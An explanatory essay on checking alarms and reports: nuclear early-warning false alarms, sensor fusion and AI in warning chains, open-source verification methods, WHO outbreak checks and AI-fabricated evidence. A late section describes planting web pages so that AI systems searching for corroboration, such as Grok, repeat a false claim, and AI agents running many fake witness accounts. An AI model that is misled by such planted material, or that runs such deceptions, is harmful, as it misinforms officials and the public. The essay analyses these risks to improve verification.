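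Historians disagree about which of these alarms led to the phone calls that Robert Gates, the former CIA director, describes in his memoirs. Gates says that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a 3 a.m. call reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then a second call raising the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates attributes the false alarm to exercise tapes, which fits November. But 2,200, a figure made of twos and zeros, looks more like the June fault than like the 1,400 missiles that another National Security Archive posting gives for November.

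### A cloud and a research rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov's center was responsible for validating such warnings before they went to the main early-warning command center.

Soviet designers had tried to avoid this kind of error. Their satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would appear against black space and sunlight reflected from the ground would have to pass through a lot of air, which would absorb it. Forden and colleagues calculate that the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at the time of the alarm. High clouds could then have reflected sunlight to the satellite from above most of the air that was supposed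 to absorb it. This is a reconstruction, and they describe the presence of such clouds as a guess.

Petrov expected a real attack to be massive, so he decided that nobody would start a war with five missiles and took no action. Soviet radars could not have helped in time, because they gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites had been added to extend that to 30. His reasoning was sound given what he knew, but it would have failed against an enemy who opened with a small strike.

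Accounts of what happened to Petrov differ, even from the same writer. Forden wrote with Podvig and Postol that investigators tried to make Petrov a scapegoat, but his 2008 Arms Control Wonk post, *SBIRS*, says that Petrov was court-martialed. The year after the false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping another satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a different angle. Two satellites are unlikely to catch the same reflection at once, so this was a good way to guard against false alarms from sunlight, although both satellites relied on the same physical effect.

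In January 1995 the first sensor, a Russian radar, correctly detected a rocket. American and Norwegian scientists had launched the four-stage Black Brant XII from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. By coincidence, its later stages moved at speeds and altitudes close to those of a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. It was flying away from Russia, but across the path that missiles from the United States would take to Moscow. A single Trident on that course could have carried warheads meant to explode high up and blind the radars before a larger attack.

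President Boris Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm. Russia's second sensor was a full set of satellites watching the American land-based missile fields, and Western analysts believe these showed that no launches had followed. The satellites didn't watch the oceans, so they could not rule out an attack by submarines. This may be why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. According to flight data in Postol (2022), *A Route to Armageddon*, the rocket reached its highest point after 11.6 minutes.

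Moscow has never released official details. Some Western analysts see the episode as a possible failure of Russian command, while Russian experts reply that the system worked. The known facts fit either view, because the two sides disagree about whether such an alarm should have reached the president at all.

### When the second sensor cannot help

The rule depends on having time to wait for the second sensor. Postol estimates that radar would give Russian leaders about seven or eight minutes' warning of an attack by American submarines, and lists the steps they would need to complete to launch their land-based missiles before the warheads arrived.

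| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Attacking missiles rise into the radar's view | 1 |
| Radar tracks them and estimates the size of the attack | 1 |
| Leaders and commanders confer | 1–3 |
| Commanders send the launch order and units authenticate it | 2–4 |
| Crews carry out launch procedures | 1–3 |
| Missiles get clear of their silos | 1 |
| Total | 7–13 |

The steps barely fit in the time available at best and can overrun it by five or six minutes, and none of them allows for waiting on another sensor. Postol argues that this has forced Russia to set up its weapons to launch automatically under certain conditions, but that is a much stronger claim than the timetable alone can support. Three Russian specialists he quotes wrote that new satellites, due by 2020, would let Russia detect an attack in time. Postol replies that the satellites launched so far still appear to look only across the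 edge of the earth, which would leave the oceans uncovered.

American crews have faced the same shortage of time. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, said afterwards that the incident made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". That autumn, Odom argued against plans to launch missiles on electronic warning. In a memorandum published by the Archive, he judged the warning systems "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack.

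Wright would remove the deadline. He argues that even if an attack destroyed all 450 land-based missiles the United States had in 2015, about 1,050 warheads on submarine missiles would remain, so the country could wait and still retaliate. Officials answered that a president should keep every option, and that a race to put missiles back on alert could worsen a crisis. Wright replies that there would be no reason to put missiles back on alert if the war plans contained no option to launch on warning. Waiting would also help verification, because the United States could check a missile warning against reports from its satellites that detect nuclear explosions. A cloud or research rocket is unlikely to cause a false report from those satellites.

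An attacker may also disable one of the sensors. A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere ionizes the air at 60 to 80 kilometers, and that layer absorbs radar signals. Postol illustrates this with a 1962 American test, after which a radar would have detected nothing through the affected sky for tens of minutes. If confirmation strictly required both sensors, an attacker could prevent it this way. But waiving the requirement whenever a radar stops reporting could lead to accepting a false warning, because radars also fail for ordinary reasons.

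Sensors that share equipment may not be independent, as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 showed. The 2011 instruction addresses one form of this problem. Each detection travels over two communication paths, one fast and one more likely to survive an attack, and software deletes the second copy so that it isn't counted as a second event. But the same ground station processes satellite data for both the strategic and regional warning systems. Hayes points out that a fault there could affect both, even though the regional system, which tolerates false reports, is formally separate.

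Even when two sensors detect the same object, its purpose can remain unclear. In March 1980, Soviet forces launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands during a submarine exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A second sensor would have confirmed that the missiles were real, but the officers needed a better estimate of where that one would land.

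### China and the case for fusion

China now has large warning radars and infrared satellites, so it has the equipment for a two-sensor rule. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, argue that it probably doesn't have the rule. They think the value the Chinese military places on fast reaction and its researchers' interest in fusing data from many sensors into one result both work against it.

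China's concern with speed comes from the small size of its arsenal. A small force that might not survive a first strike gains more from early launch than a large one does. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, treats rapid response and missiles on high alert as prerequisites for the nuclear force and contains very little about false alarms. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. Unlike American military analysts, the Chinese writers worried mainly about missed attacks. In 2025, China's National Defense University published praise for a Rocket Force research director who had removed security measures that slowed command and control.

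Under a two-sensor rule, an officer sees separate infrared and radar verdicts, whereas a fused system uses software, often with machine learning, to combine both sensors' measurements into a single classification. If the officer sees only "ballistic missile, high confidence", he can't tell whether both sensors detected a missile or one of them gave a very strong signal. A cloud reflection bright enough to cause a false detection by the satellite might produce that result by itself. Richter and Tom fear that operators with only minutes to act would rely on the combined verdict anyway, a case of automation bias.

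Fusing the sensors' data into one estimate nonetheless has advantages. Averaging across sensors reduces the effect of noise in any one of them, and the system can keep working if one fails. It can also detect an attack that produces a strong signal in one sensor and a faint one in the other, which a rule requiring full confirmation from both would miss. A country that fears losing its missiles on the ground therefore has reason to prefer the combined estimate. But the estimate is only as good as the software's model of when the sensors fail together, and nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to test that model.

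The two methods can also coexist. American ground stations combine satellite data into event reports, and NORAD's staff correlate information from all sources. In June 1980, duty officers recognized the false warning because they could still see the separate sensor indications on the same boards as the computer's output. Richter and Tom accept that fusion does not prove the absence of a two-sensor rule, and say that using a fused result only as advice, or running separate algorithms for each type of sensor, would suggest that one exists.

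Richter and Tom have little evidence about China's actual practice. Journal articles from a missile test complex or an air force academy show what researchers are working on, but a government might well leave its launch rules unpublished. Richter and Tom write in their summary that China "likely lacks" the safeguard, but admit in their conclusion that this is hard to judge with high confidence. Some Chinese writers take false alarms seriously. In 2021 the military newspaper *PLA Daily* published a warning against automated retaliation that cited the incidents of 1980 and 1983, and in 2024 a retired senior colonel wrote that higher readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely. Richter and Tom think that China is unlikely to maintain an automated retaliation system.

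### AI in the warning chain

Several Chinese analysts hope that AI can allow both speed and caution, according to Richter and Tom, who draw on a June 2025 article in *China Brief*. The analysts expect AI to clean up sensor data, separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide. On this view, better software could provide much of the confirmation that a second sensor provides, without the wait.

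The growing amount of data makes some automation hard to avoid. Hayes notes that crews at an American warning base see six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, while armies in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day. He assumes that AI already assists the American system, though no public figures show how many events it now detects and dismisses. He also doubts that a network designed for ballistic missiles can cope with cruise missiles and drones, even with AI. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than a large rocket, so satellites may not provide a second detection for the software to use.

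The old false alarms suggest where AI would help and where it might not. A program that looked for contradictions could have flagged the June 1980 data within seconds, because it showed 220 missiles landing before any sensor had detected them in flight. Software trained on years of satellite images should also be good at recognizing familiar reflections. Forden and colleagues note that Russia had collected more than 15 years of such data by 2000. But in September 1983 the system was in its first year of service and had not encountered that alignment with the sun before, so a classifier trained on earlier images might have been just as wrong as the original software. The exercise data of November 1979 would have been harder still, because it was designed to look like a real attack. A model that received only the warning computer's output would have had no basis for rejecting it, and officers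 would still have needed to check the satellites and radars directly, as they did at the time.

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment covers the launch decision but not how much of the preceding assessment a machine may perform. A leader could keep full authority over the launch but have only a machine's single conclusion from the combined sensor data to judge by.

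## Tracing a public report back to primary sources

An officer who receives an alert built from public posts usually doesn't know who saw the event, or whether anybody did, whereas a missile-warning crew knows which satellite or radar produced its signal. Checking the alert means tracing the claim back to a primary source. The steps that take the least effort usually come first, because any of them can end the inquiry.

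| Step | What it can settle | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the first post | Who made the claim, and when | Minutes to an hour |
| Collapse the copies | How many separate witnesses there are | Minutes to an hour |
| Fix the place and time of images | Whether a picture shows this event | Under an hour for a well-known site, a day or more for open country |
| Look for a physical trace | Whether something burned, broke or exploded there | Minutes for seismic data, hours for fire detections, hours to days for a clear satellite image |
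| Ask someone on the spot | Whether it happened, and who was hurt | Minutes with an open phone line, a day or more through official channels |

These times are rough estimates from how the tools work. Only for official answers do good measurements exist, and they come from public health.

### The first post and its copies

The analyst first searches for the exact wording of the claim, in the language of the place where the event supposedly happened, and sorts the results by time. Odd casualty figures and misspelled names are useful search terms because copies tend to preserve them. A reverse image search may find an older copy of a photograph, and a photograph that predates the event is not evidence for it. The earliest post found may not be the first, because people delete posts and many claims start in private groups that searches can't reach.

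Dates are a common source of error. Levant News' *US military denies reports of attack on Iraq’s Al-Asad airbase* displays the date 10 May 2026 on its web page, but the false report it covers must date from early 2021, because the article mentions a US airstrike "last month" that President Biden ordered in his first weeks in office. Software that took the date from the top of the page could raise an alert about al-Asad five years late.

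The next step is to work out how many witnesses the posts come from. A post counts as a copy if it links to another, translates it, or repeats a detail its writer could only have got from it. When in doubt, it is safer to treat a post as a copy unless it contains something the writer must have learned at the scene. Suppose an alert rests on 400 posts: 340 share or quote one message, 45 cite news stories based on that message, 12 give no source, and 3 carry their own video. Under that rule, the 400 posts come from at most four separate witnesses, or three if the person who wrote the first message also filmed one of the videos.

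Circular reporting is hardest to spot when it passes through an official. A militia channel claims an attack, a news agency reports the claim, and a spokesman says he is aware of the reports. A second outlet then writes that officials have acknowledged an attack. Every statement may be accurate, but the militia channel is still the only source. Asking each person in the chain "how do you know?" usually exposes this faster than searching.

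### Place, time and physical trace

A video is useful only if it shows the reported event. To find where it was filmed, an analyst lists the fixed features in the frame, such as a minaret, a water tower or the line of a ridge, and looks for the same arrangement in satellite images. One matching minaret is weak evidence in a city with hundreds of them, but four or five features in the right positions are unlikely to match by chance. The analyst can also rule out a location if a building that should be in view is missing.

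Shadows help with the time. If an object of height h casts a shadow of length s on level ground, the sun's elevation a is given by:

tan a = h / s

If a 6-metre lamp post casts an 8-metre shadow, the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon. The sun usually passes that height twice in a day, and the direction of the shadow shows whether it was morning or afternoon. An error of five degrees in that direction shifts the estimated time by roughly 15 to 30 minutes, so the method can separate a morning explosion from an afternoon one but not two explosions ten minutes apart. It also assumes that the analyst knows the date, because a video filmed on the same street at the same hour a year earlier would pass the same check.

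Phone cameras save the time, and often the coordinates, in the photo or video file. Most social media platforms remove this metadata on upload, and anyone with the original file can edit the metadata. Asking the person who posted the file for the original is still worthwhile, partly because it puts the analyst in touch with a possible witness. Determining whether the photo or video is real or synthetic is a separate problem.

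Satellites and seismometers record physical traces independently of the posts. NASA's public fire maps usually show a hot spot within about three hours of a satellite's pass. Seismic networks register large explosions within minutes. Commercial satellites can photograph a damaged roof, though the buyer may have to wait for a pass and a clear sky. But a small drone carrying a few kilograms of explosive may leave no hot spot and no tremor, so finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened. A hot spot can also mislead, because farmers burn fields and gas flares run all year. It is stronger evidence if the same place was cold the day before.

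### Asking the base

The last step is often the quickest for a military alert, because the supposed victims can be reached by phone. After the false report of an attack on al-Asad in 2021, US Central Command told Al Arabiya English that the event was "a training event, not indirect fire". This denial is useful because it also explains the report. People nearby may well have heard explosions, and they had good reason to suspect an attack because a contractor had died during a rocket attack on the base the week before.

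A denial is weaker evidence when it doesn't explain how the source knows. On 3 February 2024 the Islamic Resistance in Iraq, a network of Iran-backed militias, said it had carried out a drone strike on Harir airbase in Erbil province, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq. According to *Reports of attack on Erbil airbase ‘false’* (2024), by the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, two senior sources said no such attack had taken place. Rudaw didn't identify them or explain how they knew. The United States had struck more than 85 militia targets the night before, which gave the militias a motive to claim they had retaliated quickly. Officials in Erbil may have had a motive to play down an attack.

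The claim was also plausible, because the Pentagon had counted more than 165 attacks on its troops in Iraq and Syria since mid-October, and the same network had claimed most of them. The militias and the two sources could both have been honest if the militias launched a drone at Harir and it crashed before reaching the base.

Callers therefore do better to ask for an observation, such as "Did anything explode inside the fence between six and eight this morning, and who went to look?", than to ask "Were you attacked?", which invites an official answer. A second call to someone outside the chain of command, such as a hospital or a contractor, helps if the base has a reason to keep quiet. Commanders can delay news of casualties, but hospitals keep records and families soon ask questions, so a false denial of deaths is hard to maintain for long.

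### Grading the source and the claim

The Admiralty code is a standard way for intelligence staff to record how far they trust a report. NATO forces and some police forces use it to grade the source with a letter and the information with a number.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
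| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The two scales rate the source separately from the information. A reliable source can pass on a doubtful rumour (B4), and a source known to lie can give a correct report (E1). An anonymous account that posts about an attack for the first time should get F6, which means "unknown", though a busy reader can easily mistake it for the worst score.

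In practice, the two grades tend to match. An officer who trusts a source finds its reports believable, so A1 and B2 are more common than B4, and the second grade adds little to the first. The code also assigns one letter to a source that may be good on one subject and poor on another. A militia spokesman, for example, knows whether his side launched a drone but can only guess at the damage. The top grade for information requires confirmation from other sources, which should be independent, but a grader who sees only finished reports often can't tell whether two of them come from the same post.

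None of the grades has a numerical definition. "Usually reliable" might mean right six times in ten to one officer and nine times in ten to another. An agency could check old grades against what turned out to be true, but only if it recorded the outcomes.

US intelligence agencies have stricter rules for finished analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources and describe their quality. Directive 203 requires them to separate evidence from assumption. It also ties words to probabilities, so "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Confidence is a separate judgment about how solid the evidence is, so an analyst can put the chance of an attack at 90% but have low confidence in that estimate.

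The ranges are wide enough to cause problems when one claim depends on another. For example, an analyst might judge that an attack very likely happened and that, if it did, a certain militia was likely responsible. The probability that the militia attacked is then between 44% (0.80 × 0.55) and 76% (0.95 × 0.80), which runs from the top of "unlikely" to "likely" on the directive's scale. Readers also confuse confidence with likelihood, and "moderate confidence" has no fixed numerical meaning. The larger gap for automated alerts is that both directives govern finished analytic products, whereas an automated notification reaches a commander's phone before any analyst has graded the source or chosen a word for the probability.

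### The explosion at al-Ahli hospital

At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, an explosion hit the grounds of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City, killing many people who had gathered there. *Governments and International Organizations Leave the Record Uncorrected* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2023) sets out what each side said over the next six days.

Video, witnesses and statements from both warring parties confirmed almost at once that there had been an explosion. The health ministry in Hamas-run Gaza said an Israeli airstrike had hit the hospital directly and killed hundreds. Within a few hours, Israel denied this and blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, which denied the Israeli account.

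The New York Times made the ministry's claim its top headline. Poynter (2023) quotes it as "Israeli Airstrike Hits Gaza Hospital, Killing 500, Palestinian Health Ministry Says", while Pompilio and Wittes give a different wording, so even a headline's exact text can be hard to establish a week later. The newspaper later admitted in an editors' note that its early coverage had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas. Stoll's hostile column, *New York Times Editors’ Note on Gaza Hospital Coverage Is as Phony* (2023), quotes the note as saying that the top of the website had changed "within two hours", and disputes that this was a prompt correction. Two hours is fast for a newsroom, but the Times had also sent the claim out as a news alert and on social media, and changing the website could not take back what readers had already seen there.

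Governments and international bodies reacted just as quickly. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the African Union explicitly blamed Israeli bombing. Within hours, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, condemned a "strike", a word that implies somebody aimed at the hospital. The International Committee of the Red Cross assigned no blame but wrongly said the hospital had been destroyed. Jordan called off the next day's summit between Biden and Arab leaders. Britain, Germany and the European Commission said the facts were not yet established. Meanwhile, according to Stars and Stripes, automated systems were sending alerts about the explosion to policymakers, military leaders and intelligence officials around the world.

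The early case against Israel had fewer independent sources than it seemed to. The ministry and Hamas belonged to the same government. Archbishop Hosam Naum, who oversees the hospital, said he also suspected Israel, because its military had called at least three times to urge the staff to evacuate. He was a primary source for the warnings, but his view of what had exploded was an inference that anyone who knew of the calls might have drawn.

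Israel, itself a party to the war, supported its case with video, drone images that showed no bomb crater, and a recording that it said captured two Hamas operatives discussing a misfire. The United States backed Israel the next day, citing intelligence, missile activity and public video. Unnamed US officials told the Times that infrared satellite data showed a launch from Palestinian fighter positions. If so, that was evidence Israel had not supplied, though outsiders couldn't inspect it.

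The Wall Street Journal, the Associated Press and CNN then examined the public footage and concluded that a rocket from Gaza had failed. They do not count as three independent sources, because they examined the same few clips. Forensic Architecture, a university research group, instead thought a munition had come from the Israeli side, and Al Jazeera argued that an Israeli missile had intercepted a Palestinian rocket.

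The New York Times reported on 24 October that the missile in the most widely cited clip had been fired from Israel and had exploded miles from the hospital, so it had no bearing on the case. This finding removed a popular piece of evidence for a misfire but did not rule one out. Human Rights Watch concluded the following month that the evidence pointed to a misfired rocket, and called for a full investigation.

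No independent body counted the dead either. Gaza's authorities gave figures between 500 and 833 before settling on 471, while the US estimated between 100 and 300. Images showed that the explosion was in the car park, not the building. That is consistent with fewer deaths than a direct hit on a full hospital would likely cause, but it doesn't establish the number.

Pompilio and Wittes argue that the international organisations behaved worse than the press, since the Times at least corrected itself. They wrote while the investigations still conflicted, and they are more certain of the cause than the public evidence then justified. Their criticism still holds, because the officials who blamed Israel on the first evening could not have known whether they were right. An alert that matched the evidence at 7:30 p.m. would have listed an explosion at the hospital as confirmed, the toll as one party's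 claim, and the cause as unknown.

### Software that checks its own alerts

Dataminr says on a page for military customers that its software checks an initial signal by looking for "corroborating patterns or clusters" in text, images, video and sensor data. The company says this "AI-powered cross-source verification" ensures that alerts are accurate.

Software can search 150 languages for the earliest post, match near-identical images and group reworded copies far faster than an analyst, but it has more difficulty with links that leave no public trail. If two people post about an attack because the same friend phoned them both, their posts will have different wording and times, and no connection that a program can find.

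The al-Ahli explosion would have been a hard test for a program that looks for clusters across text, images and video. It would have found all three within minutes and correctly confirmed an explosion. It would also have found thousands of posts blaming Israel, in many languages and from dozens of governments and news organisations, most of which traced back to one ministry. Video of the fire would have supported the posts about the explosion but not shown who was responsible. Unless the software checks each part of the claim separately, good evidence for the explosion makes the attribution look corroborated too. Sensor data would help more than further posts, if the sensor covered the site.

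Dataminr gives no error rate for its cross-checking either. The most useful figure would be the share of false initial signals that this second stage confirms. A buyer can measure this by recording every initial signal over a few months, including those the software dropped, and asking someone at each location what happened.

Public health agencies come closer to publishing such figures, because they screen the news for outbreaks and record what became of the signals.

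| System | Items screened | Events | Items per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO), average month | 60,000 | 35 | about 1,700 |
| WHO, 2024 | over 1.2 million | 494 | about 2,400 |
| Nigeria, September 2017 to June 2018 | 43,631 | 63 | 693 |
| South Korea, June to October 2023 | nearly 100,000 | 425 | about 235 |

The monthly averages come from Hamblion (2023), in *IHR Operational Processes*, and the 2024 total from WHO's *Strengthening the global architecture for health emergency prevention, preparedness, response and resilience* (2025). *Evaluation of National Event-Based Surveillance, Nigeria, 2016–2018* gives the Nigerian count, and the EIOS Newsletter gives the Korean one. The ratios show how little of what an automated search collects remains after human checking. They are not false-alarm rates, because many of the items are duplicates or unrelated to an outbreak,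 the agencies define an event differently, and some of WHO's events come directly from governments.

The Nigerian evaluation also tracked signals after screening. Staff passed 138 signals to surveillance officers for investigation, and the central log recorded 63 of them (46%) as verified. The log showed that an investigation had begun for 72 signals, but the officers' own records contained only 4 of those. The officers may have made checks they didn't record, but a reader of the central log could not use their records to confirm that an event marked "verified" had been verified.

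### How WHO checks an outbreak before acting

WHO has checked rumours of disease in this way since 1997. The stakes resemble those of a military alert, since a missed outbreak kills people and a false report can damage a country's trade and tourism. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes the current procedure.

Software called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) collects news, social media, official websites and expert blogs, and helps analysts filter them. The analysts compare each promising item with other reports and with the normal level of disease in that place, and consult specialists. They then discard it, watch it for up to two weeks, or treat it as a signal that needs verification. To verify a signal, WHO can ask the health ministry through its staff, who are based in 147 countries and territories. It can also send a formal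 request to the country's focal point, an office that must be reachable at all times.

The International Health Regulations, which are legally binding on 196 states, require a government to acknowledge the formal request and provide the information it has within 24 hours. The government does not need proof by then and can comply by reporting that its laboratory is still testing samples.

WHO (2022) counted 7,321 events from 2001 to 2020, of which it substantiated 68%. It classed another 15% as "no outbreak", meaning that case numbers were normal, and discarded 7% as posing no international risk. It could not verify 5%, and most of the rest had no recorded outcome. The 68% doesn't measure how reliable rumours are, because the total includes events that governments reported themselves. The substantiated share was 84% in Africa and 57% in the Americas, but the African office didn't enter every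 request and was less likely to record those that proved false.

Governments were the first source for only about a third of the substantiated events. WHO learned of the others through its own offices, the media and other channels. If it had waited for official notification, it would have learned of many real outbreaks later or not at all.

Replies have often missed the deadline. In the Americas, WHO received 39% of them within 24 hours in 2018, according to WHO (2020). In 2020 the figure was 62%, the highest on record there. Of that year's 42 requests, 26 got an answer within a day, 8 within two days and 4 later, while 4 got none. Europe's rate rose from 67% in 2018 to 88% in 2020, though on only 17 requests in 2020. WHO thinks the urgency of the COVID-19 pandemic probably explains much of the improvement. For 2022, Hamblion reports that 66% of replies arrived in 24 to 48 hours.

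Confirmation can be quick. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) reviews the first two years of the system. WHO's team verified most reports within a few days, and important ones usually within 48 hours. Two of the 246 outbreaks it announced to health professionals could not be substantiated later. The team also investigated 69 reports it did not announce. Four were unfounded, including two reports of smallpox, and seven remained unresolved. These are very good results, but WHO's own staff produced the figures and had already screened the 246 outbreaks before announcing them.

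Grein and colleagues also found that a median of 18 days passed between the start of an outbreak and the first report to WHO. Two or three days of checking added little to that delay. Later evidence on the causes of delay is mixed. *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats* attributes many late responses to slow verification. But *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations*, a study of herding communities in Ethiopia, found that 81% of the signals staff verified took less than a day to check, while the median response to community reports came after nine days. Where field staff can check a signal in person, verification is unlikely to be the main delay.

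Armed forces could adopt several of these practices: a named contact who must answer, a deadline, a category for claims that nobody can verify, and a record of how each case ended. WHO's deadline would be too long, because an outbreak develops over weeks, while a commander may want to respond to an attack the same evening. An adversary also has no duty to reply. Even WHO depends on governments that may prefer not to reply, so it also asks its own local staff and aid organisations.

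WHO did not apply the same care to the explosion at al-Ahli hospital. According to Pompilio and Wittes, it condemned an "attack" on the hospital and then immediately discussed Israel's evacuation orders, implying that Israel was responsible. WHO's public health intelligence work covers threats from armed conflict as well as disease, but it treated the explosion as a deliberate attack while the cause was still in dispute.

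The procedure can also fail when the check cannot detect the event. On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri, a province in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. WHO (2026) reports that a laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, tested 20 samples for Ebola and all were negative. The national laboratory in Kinshasa then found Ebola in eight samples on 15 May, three weeks after the first known patient fell ill. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.

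MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains the negative results. The rapid test detects only the Ebola virus species that caused most earlier outbreaks, but Bundibugyo virus caused this one. The test would have been negative whether or not the patients had Bundibugyo, so its likelihood ratio for that disease was one. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who heads the national laboratory, told reporters that staff in Bunia had set the negative samples aside instead of sending them on. MyJoyOnline quotes him as saying, "The reflex should have been to contact Kinshasa."

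## When the evidence itself is fabricated

Tracing a report back to its source works well against honest mistakes, but a deceiver can learn the procedure and prepare for it. He only has to plant false evidence in the sources that the checker consults. If an officer routinely looks for a photograph and two witnesses, the deceiver needs one fake picture and two fake social media accounts, and he can ignore the local hospital if nobody is going to phone it.

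In early 2026, European newsrooms accepted fake photographs of Iran as real. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) traces the pictures, some made with AI and some altered by people, to an Iranian agency called SalamPix. It supplied the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them on to other agencies. The German magazine Der Spiegel got its SalamPix material through three suppliers that all had it from Abaca, so an editor who found the same picture in all three databases would still have had only one source.

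The newsrooms had followed their normal procedure. German law generally lets them rely on material from agencies they work with. The broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which published Baig and Kietzmann's article, receives about 140,000 agency images a day and had also used SalamPix pictures. Its fact-checkers judged one SalamPix picture, supposedly of a protest in November 2022, to be AI-generated, so fakes may have been in the agencies' databases for more than three years.

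### Four ways to fake a confirmation

Current video generators let a deceiver fabricate footage from a genuine image. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 16,056 fake clips made this way from the opening frames of 1,830 real videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Because each clip starts with a real frame, an analyst who matches landmarks such as a minaret or water tower will correctly confirm the place, although everything after that frame is invented.

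Putting a false date or place on genuine footage takes less effort than generating fake footage with AI, and is more common. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected more than 150,000 cases from Community Notes, the system through which users of X add corrections to misleading posts. Real material with a misleading caption made up 60% of the image cases and 76% of the video cases, while AI-generated material made up 16% and 13%. These shares describe only posts that somebody flagged, but the gap is wide. Software that looks for traces of AI will pass a relabelled video because the video contains none.

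Coordinated accounts can imitate independent witnesses. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, an article for the military affairs site War on the Rocks, Krohley (2025) claims that one system of AI agents can run thousands of accounts, each with its own character and posting history, but he gives no measurement to support the number. Even a few dozen such accounts would defeat the usual test for copies, because each could describe the false event in different words and with different small details. A better test is to ask each supposed witness for something only a person at the scene could supply, such as a new photograph from the other side of the street.

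A deceiver can also plant web pages for AI systems to collect. These pages can work even if no person reads them, as long as a program searching for corroboration counts them. Krohley warns that military AI platforms fed on online data could recommend action based on "synthetic realities", though he cites no case of this happening. Better evidence shows that people already use chatbots' answers as verification. Chrysidis and colleagues found Community Notes that linked to answers from Grok, the chatbot built into X, to support a correction. If planted pages changed Grok's answer, a note could present the false claim to readers as a fact-check.

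### The Pentagon image of May 2023

On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter users spread a picture that appeared to show smoke rising from the Pentagon. *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that the S&P 500 fell about 0.3% just after 10 a.m., while the picture was circulating. An Associated Press report in the Dumas Clarion says the Russian state-backed outlet RT was among the media that repeated the claim.

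People who could see the Pentagon corrected the report. Just before 10:30, the Arlington County fire department wrote that there was no explosion at or near the building. Michigan Public (2023) quotes a joint denial by the department and the Pentagon's police force. Kertscher, of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, says local authorities debunked the report within 20 minutes. He also notes that the building in the picture was not the Pentagon, so anyone who compared the picture with a real photograph of the Pentagon could have rejected it.

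Some traders apparently believed the picture, or expected others to, but there is no public evidence that any official based a decision on it. It was also unusually easy to disprove, because thousands of people work at the supposed site and the local fire department uses social media. The same picture captioned as a remote outpost might have taken much longer to disprove.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

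During four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a deepfake (an AI-altered recording of a real person) circulated in which the Pakistani military's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. According to The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* (2025), its makers had spliced fabricated material into footage of a genuine news conference, so a viewer who looked up the conference would have found that it had taken place.

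Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025) reported that the video had nearly 700,000 shares on X by 9 May. The video also reached prime-time television debates, according to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*, which dates its spread to the night of 7 May. The Express Tribune places its spread after a news conference on 8 May. Either way, fact-checkers exposed it within about two days, and X users attached a Community Note. A deepfake of President Trump threatening to "destroy Pakistan" did little damage because Indian fact-checkers debunked it quickly.

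Older and cruder material confused people at least as much. RNZ (2025) reports that several news outlets used footage of a 2023 naval drill as proof that India had attacked the port of Karachi. BOOM (2025), an Indian fact-checking outlet, found old or unrelated material in 64% of the 101 fact-checks it published that month, while only 13 concerned AI.

Governments also spread false footage. On 8 May, the Pakistani government's official X account posted a video that opened with a clip from Arma 3, a video game released in 2013, according to Semafor's *Why a decade-old video game still fuels social media hoaxes* (2025). The staff may have believed the clip was real or may not have cared. Either way, an officer who relied on the account as an official source could have mistaken game footage for government evidence of a real event.

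*Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, argues that disinformation "fed into real-world escalation". This is plausible, since a public that believes its navy has just struck Karachi may be less willing to accept a ceasefire. But proving it would require identifying a decision and showing what the person who made it had seen and believed. No such decision by either government is publicly known.

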